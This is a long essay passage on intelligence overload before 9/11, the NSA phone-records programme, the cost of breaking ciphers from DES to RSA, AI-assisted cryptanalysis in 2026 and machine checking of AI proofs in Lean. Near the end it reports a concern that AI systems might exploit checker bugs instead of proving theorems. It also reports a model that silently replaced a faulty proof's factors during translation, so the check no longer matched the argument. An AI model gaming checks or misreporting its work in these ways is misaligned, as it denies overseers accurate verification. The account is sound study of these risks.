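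The declassified text does not quote the conversations, but their wording had reached the press that June. Buncombe (2002) quoted the two remarks as "the match is about to begin" and "tomorrow is zero hour" in *US intercepted al-Qa'ida warning on 10 September*. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn, citing unnamed government sources, quoted the first as "the match begins tomorrow". According to Buncombe, the intercepts were considered "high priority" but not "top priority". The filters had evidently picked out two conversations worth translating, which then had to wait for a translator.

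A prompt translation would probably not have stopped the attacks. Neither conversation indicated a place or a method, and the Joint Inquiry could not establish that the speakers were referring to the hijackings. On 10 September an analyst would have had two vague remarks to add to that summer's other warnings, and at most they might have supported a general alert.

The delay reflected a wider shortage of linguists. NSA's linguists scanned this kind of material promptly but translated only the most important items. The agency had few Arabic linguists, and they also worked on other targets in the region. In 2002 qualified language analysts were doing only about 30 per cent of its work in the main counterterrorism languages, partly because it had just transferred in many people who were new to the subject. The FBI had not reviewed or translated 35 per cent of the Arabic material from its intelligence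 wiretaps and searches, and it expected the figure to reach 41 per cent in 2003 unless it hired more Arabic speakers.

NSA's priorities did little to help it decide what to read first, because the list was so long that almost any message could match something on it. By September 2001 other parts of the government had given the agency some 1,500 formal requirements, which it had broken down into almost 200,000 pieces of information they wanted. NSA could not show the inquiry the software its analysts were using to find important messages. Its language analysts still did most of their work with pencil and paper, and many kept their own records on index cards.

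Material in English could also go unread. In March 2000 the CIA's Counterterrorist Center received a cable reporting that Nawaf al-Hazmi, later one of the September 11 hijackers, had travelled to the United States. The sender had marked it "information only", and CIA director George Tenet testified that nobody at headquarters read it. The centre had three analysts working full time on al-Qaeda that year. A former head of the centre said its officers were doing too many other things at once, and that they should have put al-Hazmi on a watchlist.

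The FBI did not know how many leads it had left unchecked. In September 2002 its computer system listed 68,000 unassigned counterterrorism leads, some dating back to 1995. The head of one FBI unit said agents had dealt with many of them by e-mail without recording this in the system, which they found too cumbersome to use.

### Volume or sharing

Several officials told the inquiry that failures to share information had done serious damage. A former FBI agent rated information sharing with the CIA at "a 2 or a 1.5" out of ten. There is good evidence that these failures mattered more than the volume of messages. In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix warned that Osama bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools. In August, FBI agents in Minneapolis detained Zacarias Moussaoui, a flight student they suspected of planning a hijacking. The same unit at FBI headquarters handled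 both matters, but nobody connected them, and the Minneapolis agents had no reliable way to search for the Phoenix warning.

The Phoenix warning was already in English and had reached headquarters, so faster translation would have made no difference. The warning needed a reader who also knew about Moussaoui. The filters described above test each message separately, but a message's importance can depend on another message in someone else's files.

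However, every document an agency shares is one more that somebody has to read. If each agency had sent the others all its raw material, unread cables like the one about al-Hazmi would probably have become more common. The director of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) made a more practical request, asking for the important intelligence in the CIA's cables without the operational details. The DIA later identified four leads that its analysts could have followed in early 2000 if they had seen that material.

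A third kind of error was misjudging the relevance of information. In 2000 the agencies learned that someone called "Khaled" had contacted a suspected terrorist facility in the Middle East. They left some of the information out of their reports because they judged it unrelated to terrorism. They discovered only after the attacks that the caller was Khalid al-Mihdhar, one of the hijackers, and that he had been living in the United States at the time.

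### The US telephone-records programme

In late 2001 NSA began to collect American telephone records in bulk, in the hope of finding contacts like al-Mihdhar's. The records gave the numbers, date, time and duration of each call, but not what the callers said. The programme ran on presidential authority until a secret court approved it in May 2006, and it became public in June 2013, when *The Guardian* published documents from the NSA contractor Edward Snowden. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) explains how it worked. (The board is an independent agency that reviews US counterterrorism programmes.)

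An analyst could not browse the records freely. One of 22 officials first had to find a reasonable suspicion that a number was associated with terrorism. The analyst could then follow its contacts for up to three steps, which the agency called hops. If every number had 75 new contacts, the results would grow as follows:

| Hop | Numbers added | Time to check them at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
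| First | 75 | 6 hours |
| Second | 5,625 | 469 hours |
| Third | 421,875 | about 35,000 hours |

Checking the third hop alone would take one person more than 17 years of full-time work. Nobody checked every number, and people never saw the vast majority of the records. But the evidence weakens quickly with distance. A suspect's direct contacts may well be worth investigating, while the third hop consists largely of strangers. NSA's technicians also removed some numbers with very heavy traffic, because if 100,000 people call the same taxi company, each of them is only two hops from all the others.

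The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. In seven years, the programme had arguably helped to identify one previously unknown terrorism suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway. It mostly supplied more information about the contacts of people already under investigation, and much of this duplicated the FBI's own work. The board recommended ending the programme.

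In 2015 Congress replaced the programme with one in which telephone companies kept the records and NSA could obtain those within two hops of an approved number. *The History and Future of Mass Metadata Surveillance*, by the Washington watchdog group POGO, estimates that the agency collected records from more than 19 million numbers in 2018, an average of at least 484,313 for each target. To reach that many in two hops, each number would need about 700 contacts, so the board's figure of 75 was much too low for this data. POGO thinks robocalls probably inflated the total, since one automated caller can add hundreds of thousands of unrelated people to a chain.

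A report the board released in February 2020 put the cost of the new programme at about $100 million over four years. NSA had written 15 intelligence reports from the records, of which two gave the FBI information it did not already have. The FBI followed up one and decided to take no further action, and it opened an investigation based on the other. The programme therefore cost about $50 million per unique lead, although NSA had received more than 400 million call records in 2018 alone.

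The agencies replied that such counts leave out much of the programme's value. A record that confirms an investigator's suspicion may save work even if it reveals nothing new, and a search that finds no American contacts lets the FBI concentrate on other cases. Elisebeth Collins Cook, a board member, objected in a separate 2014 statement to judging the programme by a single measure. The majority accepted that ruling out American links could be useful when time was short, but doubted that this justified collecting the whole country's telephone records.

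The agencies had a point, since a codebreaker also benefits from eliminating wrong settings. But finding nothing is strong evidence only if the records are nearly complete. The bulk programme covered only certain companies, and suspects could communicate in other ways. If the records would have revealed a real American link half the time, finding none would only halve the odds that one existed, a change of about three decibans. An investigator would want much stronger evidence before closing a case.

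In 2018 NSA announced that, under the newer programme, telephone companies had sent it some records it had no authority to receive. It could not separate these from the rest, so it began deleting every call record it had obtained under the programme since 2015. NSA stopped using the programme in early 2019, after weighing its intelligence value against its cost and the problems with the records.

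## Computer-age ciphers and the price of exhaustive search, 1949–2026

Intelligence agencies came to rely on unenciphered messages and call records partly because they could not break the best ciphers. Computers made the best ciphers even harder to break. A wartime designer who wanted more keys had to build rotors and deliver them to every station. A computer cipher's key is a string of ones and zeros, and each extra digit, or bit, doubles the number of possible keys at almost no cost.

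The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), today's most widely used cipher for bulk data, scrambles each block of a message in 10 rounds with a 128-bit key and 14 rounds with a 256-bit key. The longer key therefore requires about 40 per cent more work from the user, but it multiplies the number of keys a codebreaker must search by 2¹²⁸. Faster computers do not help the codebreaker catch up, because if both sides' machines double in speed, the codebreaker can search keys one bit longer in the same time, and the user can cancel that gain by adding one bit to the key.

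### Nash's letter to the NSA

In early 1955, the American mathematician John Nash, later famous for his work on game theory, argued to the NSA that a cipher can be secure in practice if computing its key takes long enough. He accepted that a fairly short stretch of ciphertext determines the key, as Shannon had shown in 1949. But in a passage that appears in LibreTexts' *Basing Cryptography on Limits of Computation*, he added that this does not account for how hard the key is to compute.

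Nash (1955) wrote that a cipher with an r-bit key can easily defeat an enemy who tries all 2ʳ keys if r is large enough. Cruder ciphers fail because the enemy can work out the key one substitution at a time. He proposed classifying ciphers by how fast the work of finding the key grows as the key gets longer, with exponential growth as the best possible. In *John Nash's Letter to the NSA*, Hasnain quotes his conjecture that nearly all sufficiently complex ciphers achieve exponential growth, especially if the parts of the key "interact complexly with each other". Nash could not prove the conjecture and did not expect anyone else to.

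Nash also offered the agency a cipher machine, which it turned down that March. According to an internal note, his design "affords only limited security" and needed a comparatively large amount of equipment. The agency was judging the machine, not the conjecture, so its reply is little evidence of whether it saw the importance of his argument. The letters stayed secret until about 2012. Rivest and Shamir, in *The Cryptography of John Nash*, credit him with anticipating complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, by a decade and modern cryptography by two decades.

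### The price of a DES key

The US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977, and banks and other businesses soon used it widely. Its 56-bit key has 2⁵⁶ possible values, or about 72 quadrillion, which critics thought was too few. The National Bureau of Standards, which issued DES, had held a workshop in 1976 on whether anyone could build a machine to find a key.

In 1977, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, two cryptographers at Stanford University, published a design for a machine that would find DES keys by exhaustive search. According to Clayton, it would have cost $20 million and found a key a day. In 1993 the Canadian engineer Michael Wiener produced a far more detailed plan, with 57,600 special chips. In *Efficient DES Key Search*, Wiener (1994) estimated that the machine would cost $1 million and take an average of 3.5 hours to find a key. He used mature technology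 so that nobody could say the design depended on guesses about future chips.

US officials continued to describe DES as much harder to crack than this. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, built a machine to settle the matter. The *DES Key Search Project* page lists Cryptography Research and Advanced Wireless Technologies as EFF's partners. In July 1998 the machine found the key to a public challenge in 56 hours, revealing the message "It's time for those 128-, 192-, and 256-bit keys." The machine had cost less than $250,000.

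The last column below scales each machine up or down to find one key a day on average. The prices are not adjusted for inflation.

| | Machine cost | Average time per key | Hardware for one key a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffie and Hellman, 1977 (estimate) | $20 million | 1 day | $20 million |
| Wiener, 1993 (design) | $1 million | 3.5 hours | about $146,000 |
| EFF, 1998 (built) | under $250,000 | 4.5 days | about $1.1 million |

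The EFF machine was much less powerful per dollar than Wiener's design from five years earlier. Wiener's $1 million figure excluded about $500,000 in development costs, and chips cost more each when bought for a single small machine. But because the EFF machine actually worked, officials could not dismiss it as they could a design.

EFF's DES-cracking project did not make people stop using DES at once. In the foreword to EFF's book about the project, Diffie (1998) wrote that "cryptosystems have nine lives", because the world had invested so much in DES equipment. He expected people to go on using it for decades.

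### How the EFF chips discarded keys

DES enciphers a message in blocks of eight bytes. A byte can take 256 values, and a wrong key turns a block of ciphertext into eight more or less random ones. The operators gave each chip a list of the values they expected in the message, such as letters, digits and common punctuation. Each chip had 24 search units, which tried keys one after another:

1. The unit deciphered one block with the key and checked whether all eight bytes were on the list.
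2. If they were, it deciphered a second block with the same key and checked again.
3. If the second block passed too, the unit stopped, and an ordinary computer examined the key more thoroughly.

If the list contains a quarter of the possible values, a wrong key passes the first check with probability (1/4)⁸, or once in 65,536 tries, and passes both checks about once in 4.3 billion tries. A full search would therefore send about 16.8 million wrong keys to the computer. The machine tested about 90 billion keys a second and needed nine days to test every key, so the computer would receive about 21 wrong keys a second, which it could easily handle. A person who spent five minutes checking each one would need 1.4 million hours.

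Turing had planned the same division of labour when he designed a slower second tester for the bombe's stops. The EFF machine could let far more wrong candidates through because no person had to look at them until the last check. If the codebreaker knows a whole block of the message in advance, even the computer has few candidates to check. A wrong key has a 1 in 2⁶⁴ chance of producing the right eight bytes, so the chance that any wrong key among the 2⁵⁶ does so is less than half a per cent.

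### From 56 bits to 128

A 128-bit key has 72 more bits than a DES key, which multiplies the search by 2⁷², or about 4.7 × 10²¹. The EFF machine would need about 10²⁰ years to try every key, if it could test them as fast as DES keys. A billion such machines, each a million times faster, would still need more than 100,000 years.

Cheaper hardware closes this 72-bit gap very slowly. If the price of testing a key halves every 18 months, each halving lets the same budget search keys one bit longer, so closing the gap takes 108 years.

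Each extra key bit doubles the work of an exhaustive search only if the codebreaker cannot test parts of the key separately. Diffie and Hellman showed in 1977 that DES gains very little from an obvious way to strengthen it, which is to encipher everything twice with two different keys, for a total of 112 bits. A codebreaker who knows one block of the message enciphers it with all 2⁵⁶ possible first keys and stores the results. The codebreaker then deciphers the matching ciphertext with all 2⁵⁶ possible second keys and looks for a result that is already stored. About 2⁴⁸ wrong pairs of keys will match by chance, but a second known block eliminates nearly all of them.

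This "meet-in-the-middle" attack reduces the work from 2¹¹² operations to about 2⁵⁷, only twice what it takes to search for one DES key. But it needs about a million terabytes of storage, which nobody had in 1977. Banks that wanted to keep their DES equipment generally enciphered three times.

### Public-key ciphers and unproved assumptions

DES and AES, like Enigma, require both sides to share a secret key before they can communicate. Public-key ciphers, which Diffie and Hellman proposed in 1976, avoid this practical problem. In the best-known one, RSA, the receiver publishes a number that anyone can use to encipher a message but keeps secret the information needed to decipher it.

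The published number N is the product of two secret primes. With the tiny primes 3 and 11, N is 33, and the receiver might publish it with the exponent 3. To encrypt the message 4, the sender calculates 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. Because the receiver knows the primes, they can calculate (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. From this they find the private exponent, 7, because 3 × 7 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 20. Raising 31 to the power 7 and dividing by 33 leaves a remainder of 4, the original message.

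Anyone who can split 33 into 3 and 11 can break a cipher built on that number. Splitting a number of several hundred digits is vastly harder. *What AI Cannot Solve* (2026) explains that the security of such ciphers rests on the assumption that this problem is hard. Nobody has proved that no fast method exists.

Codebreakers attack RSA keys by factoring large numbers rather than trying keys one at a time. The best method known, the number field sieve, collects a huge set of arithmetical relations and combines them to find the factors. Each extra bit in an RSA key therefore adds much less work than an extra bit in an AES key, and modern RSA keys have at least 2,048 bits. In 1999 a team factored a 512-bit number in 5.2 months with 292 computers and, for the last stage, a Cray supercomputer.

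### One computation for many targets

A search of this kind can also require a large amount of setup work that an attacker does only once. David Adrian, Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Zakir Durumeric and colleagues (2015) examined an important case in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, which introduced the Logjam attack.

Diffie–Hellman key exchange lets two computers agree on a secret key over a public line. Both use the same large prime p and starting number g. One picks a secret number a and sends the remainder when gᵃ is divided by p. The other does the same with a secret number b. Each can then calculate the remainder when gᵃᵇ is divided by p, which becomes their shared key. An eavesdropper has to recover a or b, a problem called the discrete logarithm.

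The number field sieve also solves this problem, and most of its computation depends only on the prime. Millions of servers used the same few primes, partly because standards recommended them and software included them. Adrian and colleagues measured the computation needed for a 512-bit prime and estimated it for larger ones. A core-year is the computation one processor core does in a year.

| Size of prime | Work done once for the prime | Work for each connection |
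|---|---|---|
| 512 bits | about 10 core-years | 10 core-minutes |
| 768 bits | 36,500 core-years | 2 core-days |
| 1,024 bits | 45 million core-years | 30 core-days |

At 1,024 bits, the shared work would take 45 million core-years, far too much to justify for reading one connection. Spread over a million connections, it would come to 45 core-years each. The separate work for each connection would add up to as much as the shared work only after the attacker had read about 550 million connections.

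Adrian and colleagues thought special hardware costing a few hundred million dollars could process one 1,024-bit prime a year. Processing the most common prime would have let an eavesdropper read connections to 18 per cent of the million most popular secure websites. Processing a second would have done the same for two-thirds of the servers for virtual private networks. They noted that leaked NSA documents about reading such networks were consistent with the agency having done this, but the documents do not prove it.

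The Polish catalogue of Enigma cycles also took a lot of work to prepare and then made each key quick to find, but a new reflector immediately made it useless. Websites could have made an eavesdropper's preparatory work useless by choosing new primes, which takes a computer little time, but few administrators had any reason to think about it.

### Bugs, weak settings and open devices

The Logjam attack itself took less computation. In the 1990s, US export rules had limited foreign customers to weak encryption, and many servers still supported the old 512-bit setting. An attacker in the middle of a connection could trick both computers into using it. Once the shared computation was done, the attacker could find the key in about a minute. About 8 per cent of the million most popular sites were vulnerable.

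Other attackers have exploited the software that makes keys. A library for security chips made by Infineon, a German manufacturer, saved time by choosing RSA primes of a special form. Matúš Nemec and colleagues showed in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (2017) that an attacker could guess part of this form and use a known method to find the rest. Breaking a vulnerable 2,048-bit key would take at most about 141 years on one processor core, or two months on a thousand. An ordinary key of the same length would have been far too hard for anyone to break.

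A large enough quantum computer could factor RSA keys quickly. Post-quantum ciphers should resist quantum computers, but they need new software, which brings new bugs. Bernstein (2026) tries to estimate how many signature keys attackers will be able to break through flaws in this software. He favours using an older kind of signature alongside the new one, so that an attacker would have to defeat both.

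An encrypted message also has to be readable at both ends, where it can be copied without breaking the cipher. In 2020 French police did this by putting software on EncroChat phones, which many criminals used. Europol later counted 115 million conversations from more than 60,000 users, which gave the police a great deal to read.

### Cheaper computation in 2026

In September 2026 two groups set factoring records within about two weeks. A team at Cognition, an AI company, factored RSA-260, a challenge number of 260 digits. Stephen Weis then factored the slightly larger RSA-896. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Weis used Anthropic's Claude to adapt existing software to graphics processors (GPUs), and that the job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years.

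Accounts conflicted over how much AI had contributed to the first record. Scientific American wrote that it had apparently played no part, while *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) reports that the team built and ran its program with Devin, Cognition's AI coding system. Nobody disputed the answer, because anyone could check it by dividing the long number by the 130-digit factor.

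Both groups used the number field sieve unchanged. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation* credits AI with the engineering, which it estimates took a quarter to an eighth of the usual time. It puts the computing cost of factoring RSA-260 at about $400,000 and the cost of factoring a 1,024-bit key at $30 million. The 1,024-bit key is 162 bits longer and 75 times as expensive to factor, so the cost doubles about every 26 bits, whereas the cost of searching exhaustively for an AES key doubles with every bit.

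Also in September, another group forged a digital signature for a 1,024-bit RSA key, which took 1,380 core-years of computing over five months. A digital signature lets a computer check that a software update, for example, comes from its supposed sender. Schneier (2026) pointed out that the idea behind the attack dated from 2007 and that the attack did not recover the private key. It worked only on signatures without padding, the fixed data that most systems add to a message before signing it.

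Google DeepMind announced two further results on 6 November. WATTBA's *DeepMind* (2026) reports that the company's AI agents worked under human guidance with the cryptographers Nadia Heninger and Emmanuel Thomé, who had both worked on Logjam. In the first project, two agents repeated the September forgery on the same test key in 391 core-years. Antipov's Russian news report, *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (2026), says the agents wrote about 33,500 lines of code and finished in under four days. Most of the saving in computing time came from better code and organisation.

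The agents also found that padding gives less protection than experts had assumed. If the attacker controls at least 65 of the 128 bytes in the signed block, padding no longer makes the attack harder. The attacker must also get the signing device to answer about four billion requests, which a well-run service should notice. Factoring the key directly would take at least 500,000 core-years.

The second project concerned factoring many keys of the same size. Bernstein and Lange (2014), in *Batch NFS*, had already shown how to share some of the work between different RSA keys, much as Logjam shared it between connections. The agents calculated that their new method would make each additional 1,024-bit key about 30 times cheaper to factor than earlier batch methods, but nobody has yet run it. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, notes that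 2,048-bit keys remain secure.

### Cheaper discovery of weaknesses

A faster program reduces the cost of each step in an attack, but a newly discovered pattern in the cipher can remove most of the steps. AI's more important contribution in 2026 was making such discoveries cheaper.

*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes two discoveries that the company's unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview made before July. One concerned HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review in a US government competition. Earlier work had shown that a certain kind of hidden symmetry would make HAWK easier to attack, but nobody knew whether an attacker could find one. One copy of the model dismissed the idea too soon, but another found such a symmetry. The project took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in computing, and its supervisor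 was not an expert in this kind of cryptography.

The other discovery improved the best attack on a weakened AES with seven rounds instead of ten. That attack was a meet-in-the-middle attack, like the one on double DES, and the model found a way to avoid guessing one byte. The improved version is still impractical because it requires 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages. The model at first reported that there was nothing to find, and a researcher had to keep prompting it to look for something new.

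One bit of key equals one halving of the attacker's work, which gives a common scale for these results:

| Attack | Reduction in work | Equivalent in key bits | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forging a 1,024-bit RSA signature | 3.5 times | 1.8 | Better code |
| Each extra 1,024-bit RSA key in a batch (calculated) | about 30 times | 4.9 | New way to share work |
| Seven-round AES | 200 to 800 times | 7.6 to 9.6 | One fewer guess |
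| HAWK-256, a small version | 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, or 67 million times | 26 | Hidden symmetry |

The HAWK attack also does more damage to longer keys, because the symmetry it exploits roughly halves the effective key length. A program that runs 3.5 times as fast saves fewer than two bits at any key length. HAWK's users would have to double their keys to restore their security. Nash's remedy of longer keys still works because the attack takes exponential time, but larger keys would remove much of the reason for choosing HAWK. Birch (2026) reports in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* that HAWK's designers confirmed the flaw and withdrew the scheme.

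*Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (2026) argues that codebreaking suits AI particularly well because the goals are exact and a program can test the result immediately. This was true of the model's attacks on HAWK and on a weakened version of LEA, a cipher for small devices. Anthropic's researchers could choose a random key and see whether the attack recovered it. The AES attack needed too much computation to run, so people had to check the reasoning. The model found the attack in a week, but two researchers took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. They were not cryptographers, so experts might have been quicker, but there are few experts and Anthropic expects many more results.

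Evidence also suggests that AI systems still depend heavily on good engineering. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026) tested whether models could recover a secret from AIMer, a Korean signature scheme, when it had been used incorrectly. Several models set up the right equations, but they succeeded only if they also wrote their own efficient solver. When they used a general mathematics package instead, it ran out of memory or never finished. None of the successful runs used the more powerful method from the original research.

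General-purpose models have also solved old ciphers that had lacked skilled attention. AFP reported in *'Mixed feelings'* (October 2026) that the engineer Carter Church used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved historical ciphers, said people had used AI to crack most of the ciphers on his list since mid-September. A clerk had enciphered the letter with pen and paper, so the number of keys was never the main obstacle. Solving it required learning the period's language and habits and then testing one idea after another, and AI greatly reduced the human labour involved.

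### The December warnings

On 2 December 2026, the NSA and two other US bodies warned that American AI companies had made discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed", but the companies said the flaws posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the government's post-quantum standards.

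The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that the statement names no algorithm. It also contrasts the tone of the joint government warning, which found no immediate and widespread threat, with that of a notice from the NSA alone, which called the discoveries "a significant threat". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies will not publish their methods. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the discoveries reduce an attacker's work by two bits or fifty.

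The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The joint statement announced no pause, but *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all stopped by 7 December. Axios reported that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work.

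The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued against slowing down in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026). She supports careful disclosure, but thinks nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. If a rival finds the same weakness first, defenders may not learn of it until it is too late. Matthew Green, another cryptographer, had made a related point about the July results (quoted in Willison, 2026). He argued that this is a good time to find flaws in post-quantum standards because governments are still choosing them, unless AI undermines all the hard problems on which cryptography depends.

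Goldwasser's argument is stronger for research than for publication. Publishing a detailed attack would be dangerous while most systems still used the affected ciphers, and a short pause might give the systems' owners time to replace them. But a long pause would stop the testing that exposed HAWK, at a time when much of the internet is moving to ciphers that have had less scrutiny than RSA. It also would not protect messages that an eavesdropper has already recorded and can decipher whenever someone rediscovers the weakness.

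Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum ciphers in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. Many organisations will take longer. The US standards agency has long barred the use of 1,024-bit RSA keys for new signatures, but it still allows computers to accept old signatures made with them.

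## Machine checking of AI work, 2018–2026

Anthropic's researchers spent a month confirming a one-week attack on weakened AES. More generally, AI systems now produce proofs, programs and research reports much faster than people can read them. Human checking makes up most of the expense, as it does in the search for a key.

The cost of checking AI work depends on what a machine can test. A computer can check every step of a formal mathematical proof. It can find many of the bugs in an ordinary program but cannot show that none remain. For some research conclusions, experts do not agree on what would count as a test.

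### How Lean checks a proof

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Because this takes so many steps, a computer generally does the checking.

Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs. Take the statement "if P and Q are true, then Q and P are true". Its proof in Lean is a short function that takes a proof of P and a proof of Q and returns them in the opposite order. A small program called the kernel works out what the function returns and compares that with the statement. If the function returned the proof of P twice, the kernel would reject it. Longer proofs build on theorems that Lean has already checked, many of them from a shared library called Mathlib.

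The kernel applies the same rules whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) compare this to cryptography, where one party produces a certificate and another checks it. The search can be long and untrustworthy, provided the checker is small and sound. Codebreakers could similarly test a candidate key on the ciphertext without knowing how anyone had found it.

In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for all but a small fraction of bit strings, a quantum computer cannot answer a yes-or-no question about the string by reading exponentially fewer bits than an ordinary computer would. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the company's research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the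 third day of a run, and the proof checker Lean accepted it. Four Stanford researchers who had settled a special case that August then read the proof and began writing a shorter version for experts.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had helped pose the conjecture, had not yet understood the proof when he wrote *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026). He believed the proof because Lean had certified it and human experts had gone over it and understood it. The certificate was enough to establish that the theorem is true, but the experts could also explain why, which mathematicians need to know to use the ideas elsewhere.

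### The proofs of VP ≠ VNP

Later that month Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square of numbers. If the top row is a and b and the bottom row is c and d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. In larger squares, the two still add up the same products and differ only in plus and minus signs.

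The minus signs allow a great deal of cancellation, so a computer can find the determinant of an n-by-n square in roughly n³ steps. The best known method for the permanent takes about 2ⁿ steps. For n = 100, the determinant takes roughly a million steps and the permanent about 10³⁰. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that no method using additions and multiplications could find the permanent in a number of steps that grows only as a fixed power of n.

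Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives the bounds that the two companies proved. In Anthropic's version, computing the permanent takes at least

exp(c × (log n)^(4/3))

steps for some constant c. OpenAI's version has 5/4 in place of 4/3. Any fixed power of n can be written as nᵏ = exp(k × log n), and (log n)^(4/3) eventually overtakes k × log n however large k is. The bound therefore exceeds every fixed power, although it is still far below 2ⁿ.

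Anthropic's proof is 70 pages long, with 73,000 lines of Lean, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), a Chinese news report. OpenAI published its own proof, with 440,000 lines, less than four hours later. Aaronson writes that the Lean versions certify the proofs to a considerably higher standard than journals normally require. But as 新智元 points out, Lean cannot check whether the theorem in the code is the same as the one in the paper.

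### What people still have to check

On 12 November, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard set out four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof. Eight days later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean and no paper. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers Buzzard's questions one by one:

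| Question | How the communities answered it |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians intend? | Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted it for Mathlib |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported file |
| Does it prove that statement? | Two independent programs compared the theorem with Mathlib's version |
| Could it exploit a bug in Lean? | Several checkers, written by different people in different languages, accepted it |

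Machines did nearly all the work on the last three questions, with little computing time. According to Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, the fastest checker went through the whole proof in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, or about three and a half hours of single-thread work. Another took nearly 28 minutes on 80 threads. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take almost 14 years to read at 50 pages a day.

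Only people could check whether the Lean statement correctly expressed the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. The two-line statement asserts that every such point has a real part of one half, apart from a known list of exceptions. It also excludes the point 1, where zeta is undefined in ordinary mathematics but must have a value in Lean. If the person writing the statement had got the list of exceptions wrong, Lean could have certified a proof of a different theorem.

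Those two lines depend on Mathlib's definitions of zeta, complex numbers and much else. Sutherland's files show that the five theorems Alpöge proved, together with the parts of Mathlib they use, contain 51,692 declarations, compared with 1,468,418 for the whole proof. Many of the 51,692 are lemmas that Lean has checked, but the definitions must also be right. Mathematicians had already examined them over several years of using the library, so nobody had to begin that work in November.

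Lean's official manual recommends a similar division of labour for high-risk cases, including unaligned AI. Someone writes the statement in a separate "challenge" file in a trusted environment, and a program then tests the proof against that file. According to the manual, the check is meaningful only if the statement is correct.

The Lean code that comes with a paper does not always check the paper's main theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, fewer than half of them with Lean code. The mathematics poster theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes Buzzard's finding that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from later in the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered everything, but a reader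 who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed it did.

Even when the formal theorem is the right one, the written proof may contain mistakes. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the expression itself equals 1. The model was supposed to translate this argument into Lean, but it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof. Lean's check therefore confirmed the theorem but not the original argument.

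Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the paper and the Lean version of OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down. For one estimate, the paper assumes control of four extra derivatives, while the corresponding Lean theorem needs five. The mismatch matters most to mathematicians who want to reuse an estimate from the paper, because Lean may have certified only a weaker one. Bastounis and colleagues do not say that the paper is wrong. They also prove that faithfully translating mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That result covers the worst possible texts and is little guide to how hard it is to check a two-line statement.

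### Bugs in the checker

The kernel itself can contain errors. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that people had found very few serious ones before 2026, when AI models became good at finding them. Some users began to worry that an AI system might exploit a bug instead of writing the requested proof. Breitner had not seen any system try this without being told to.

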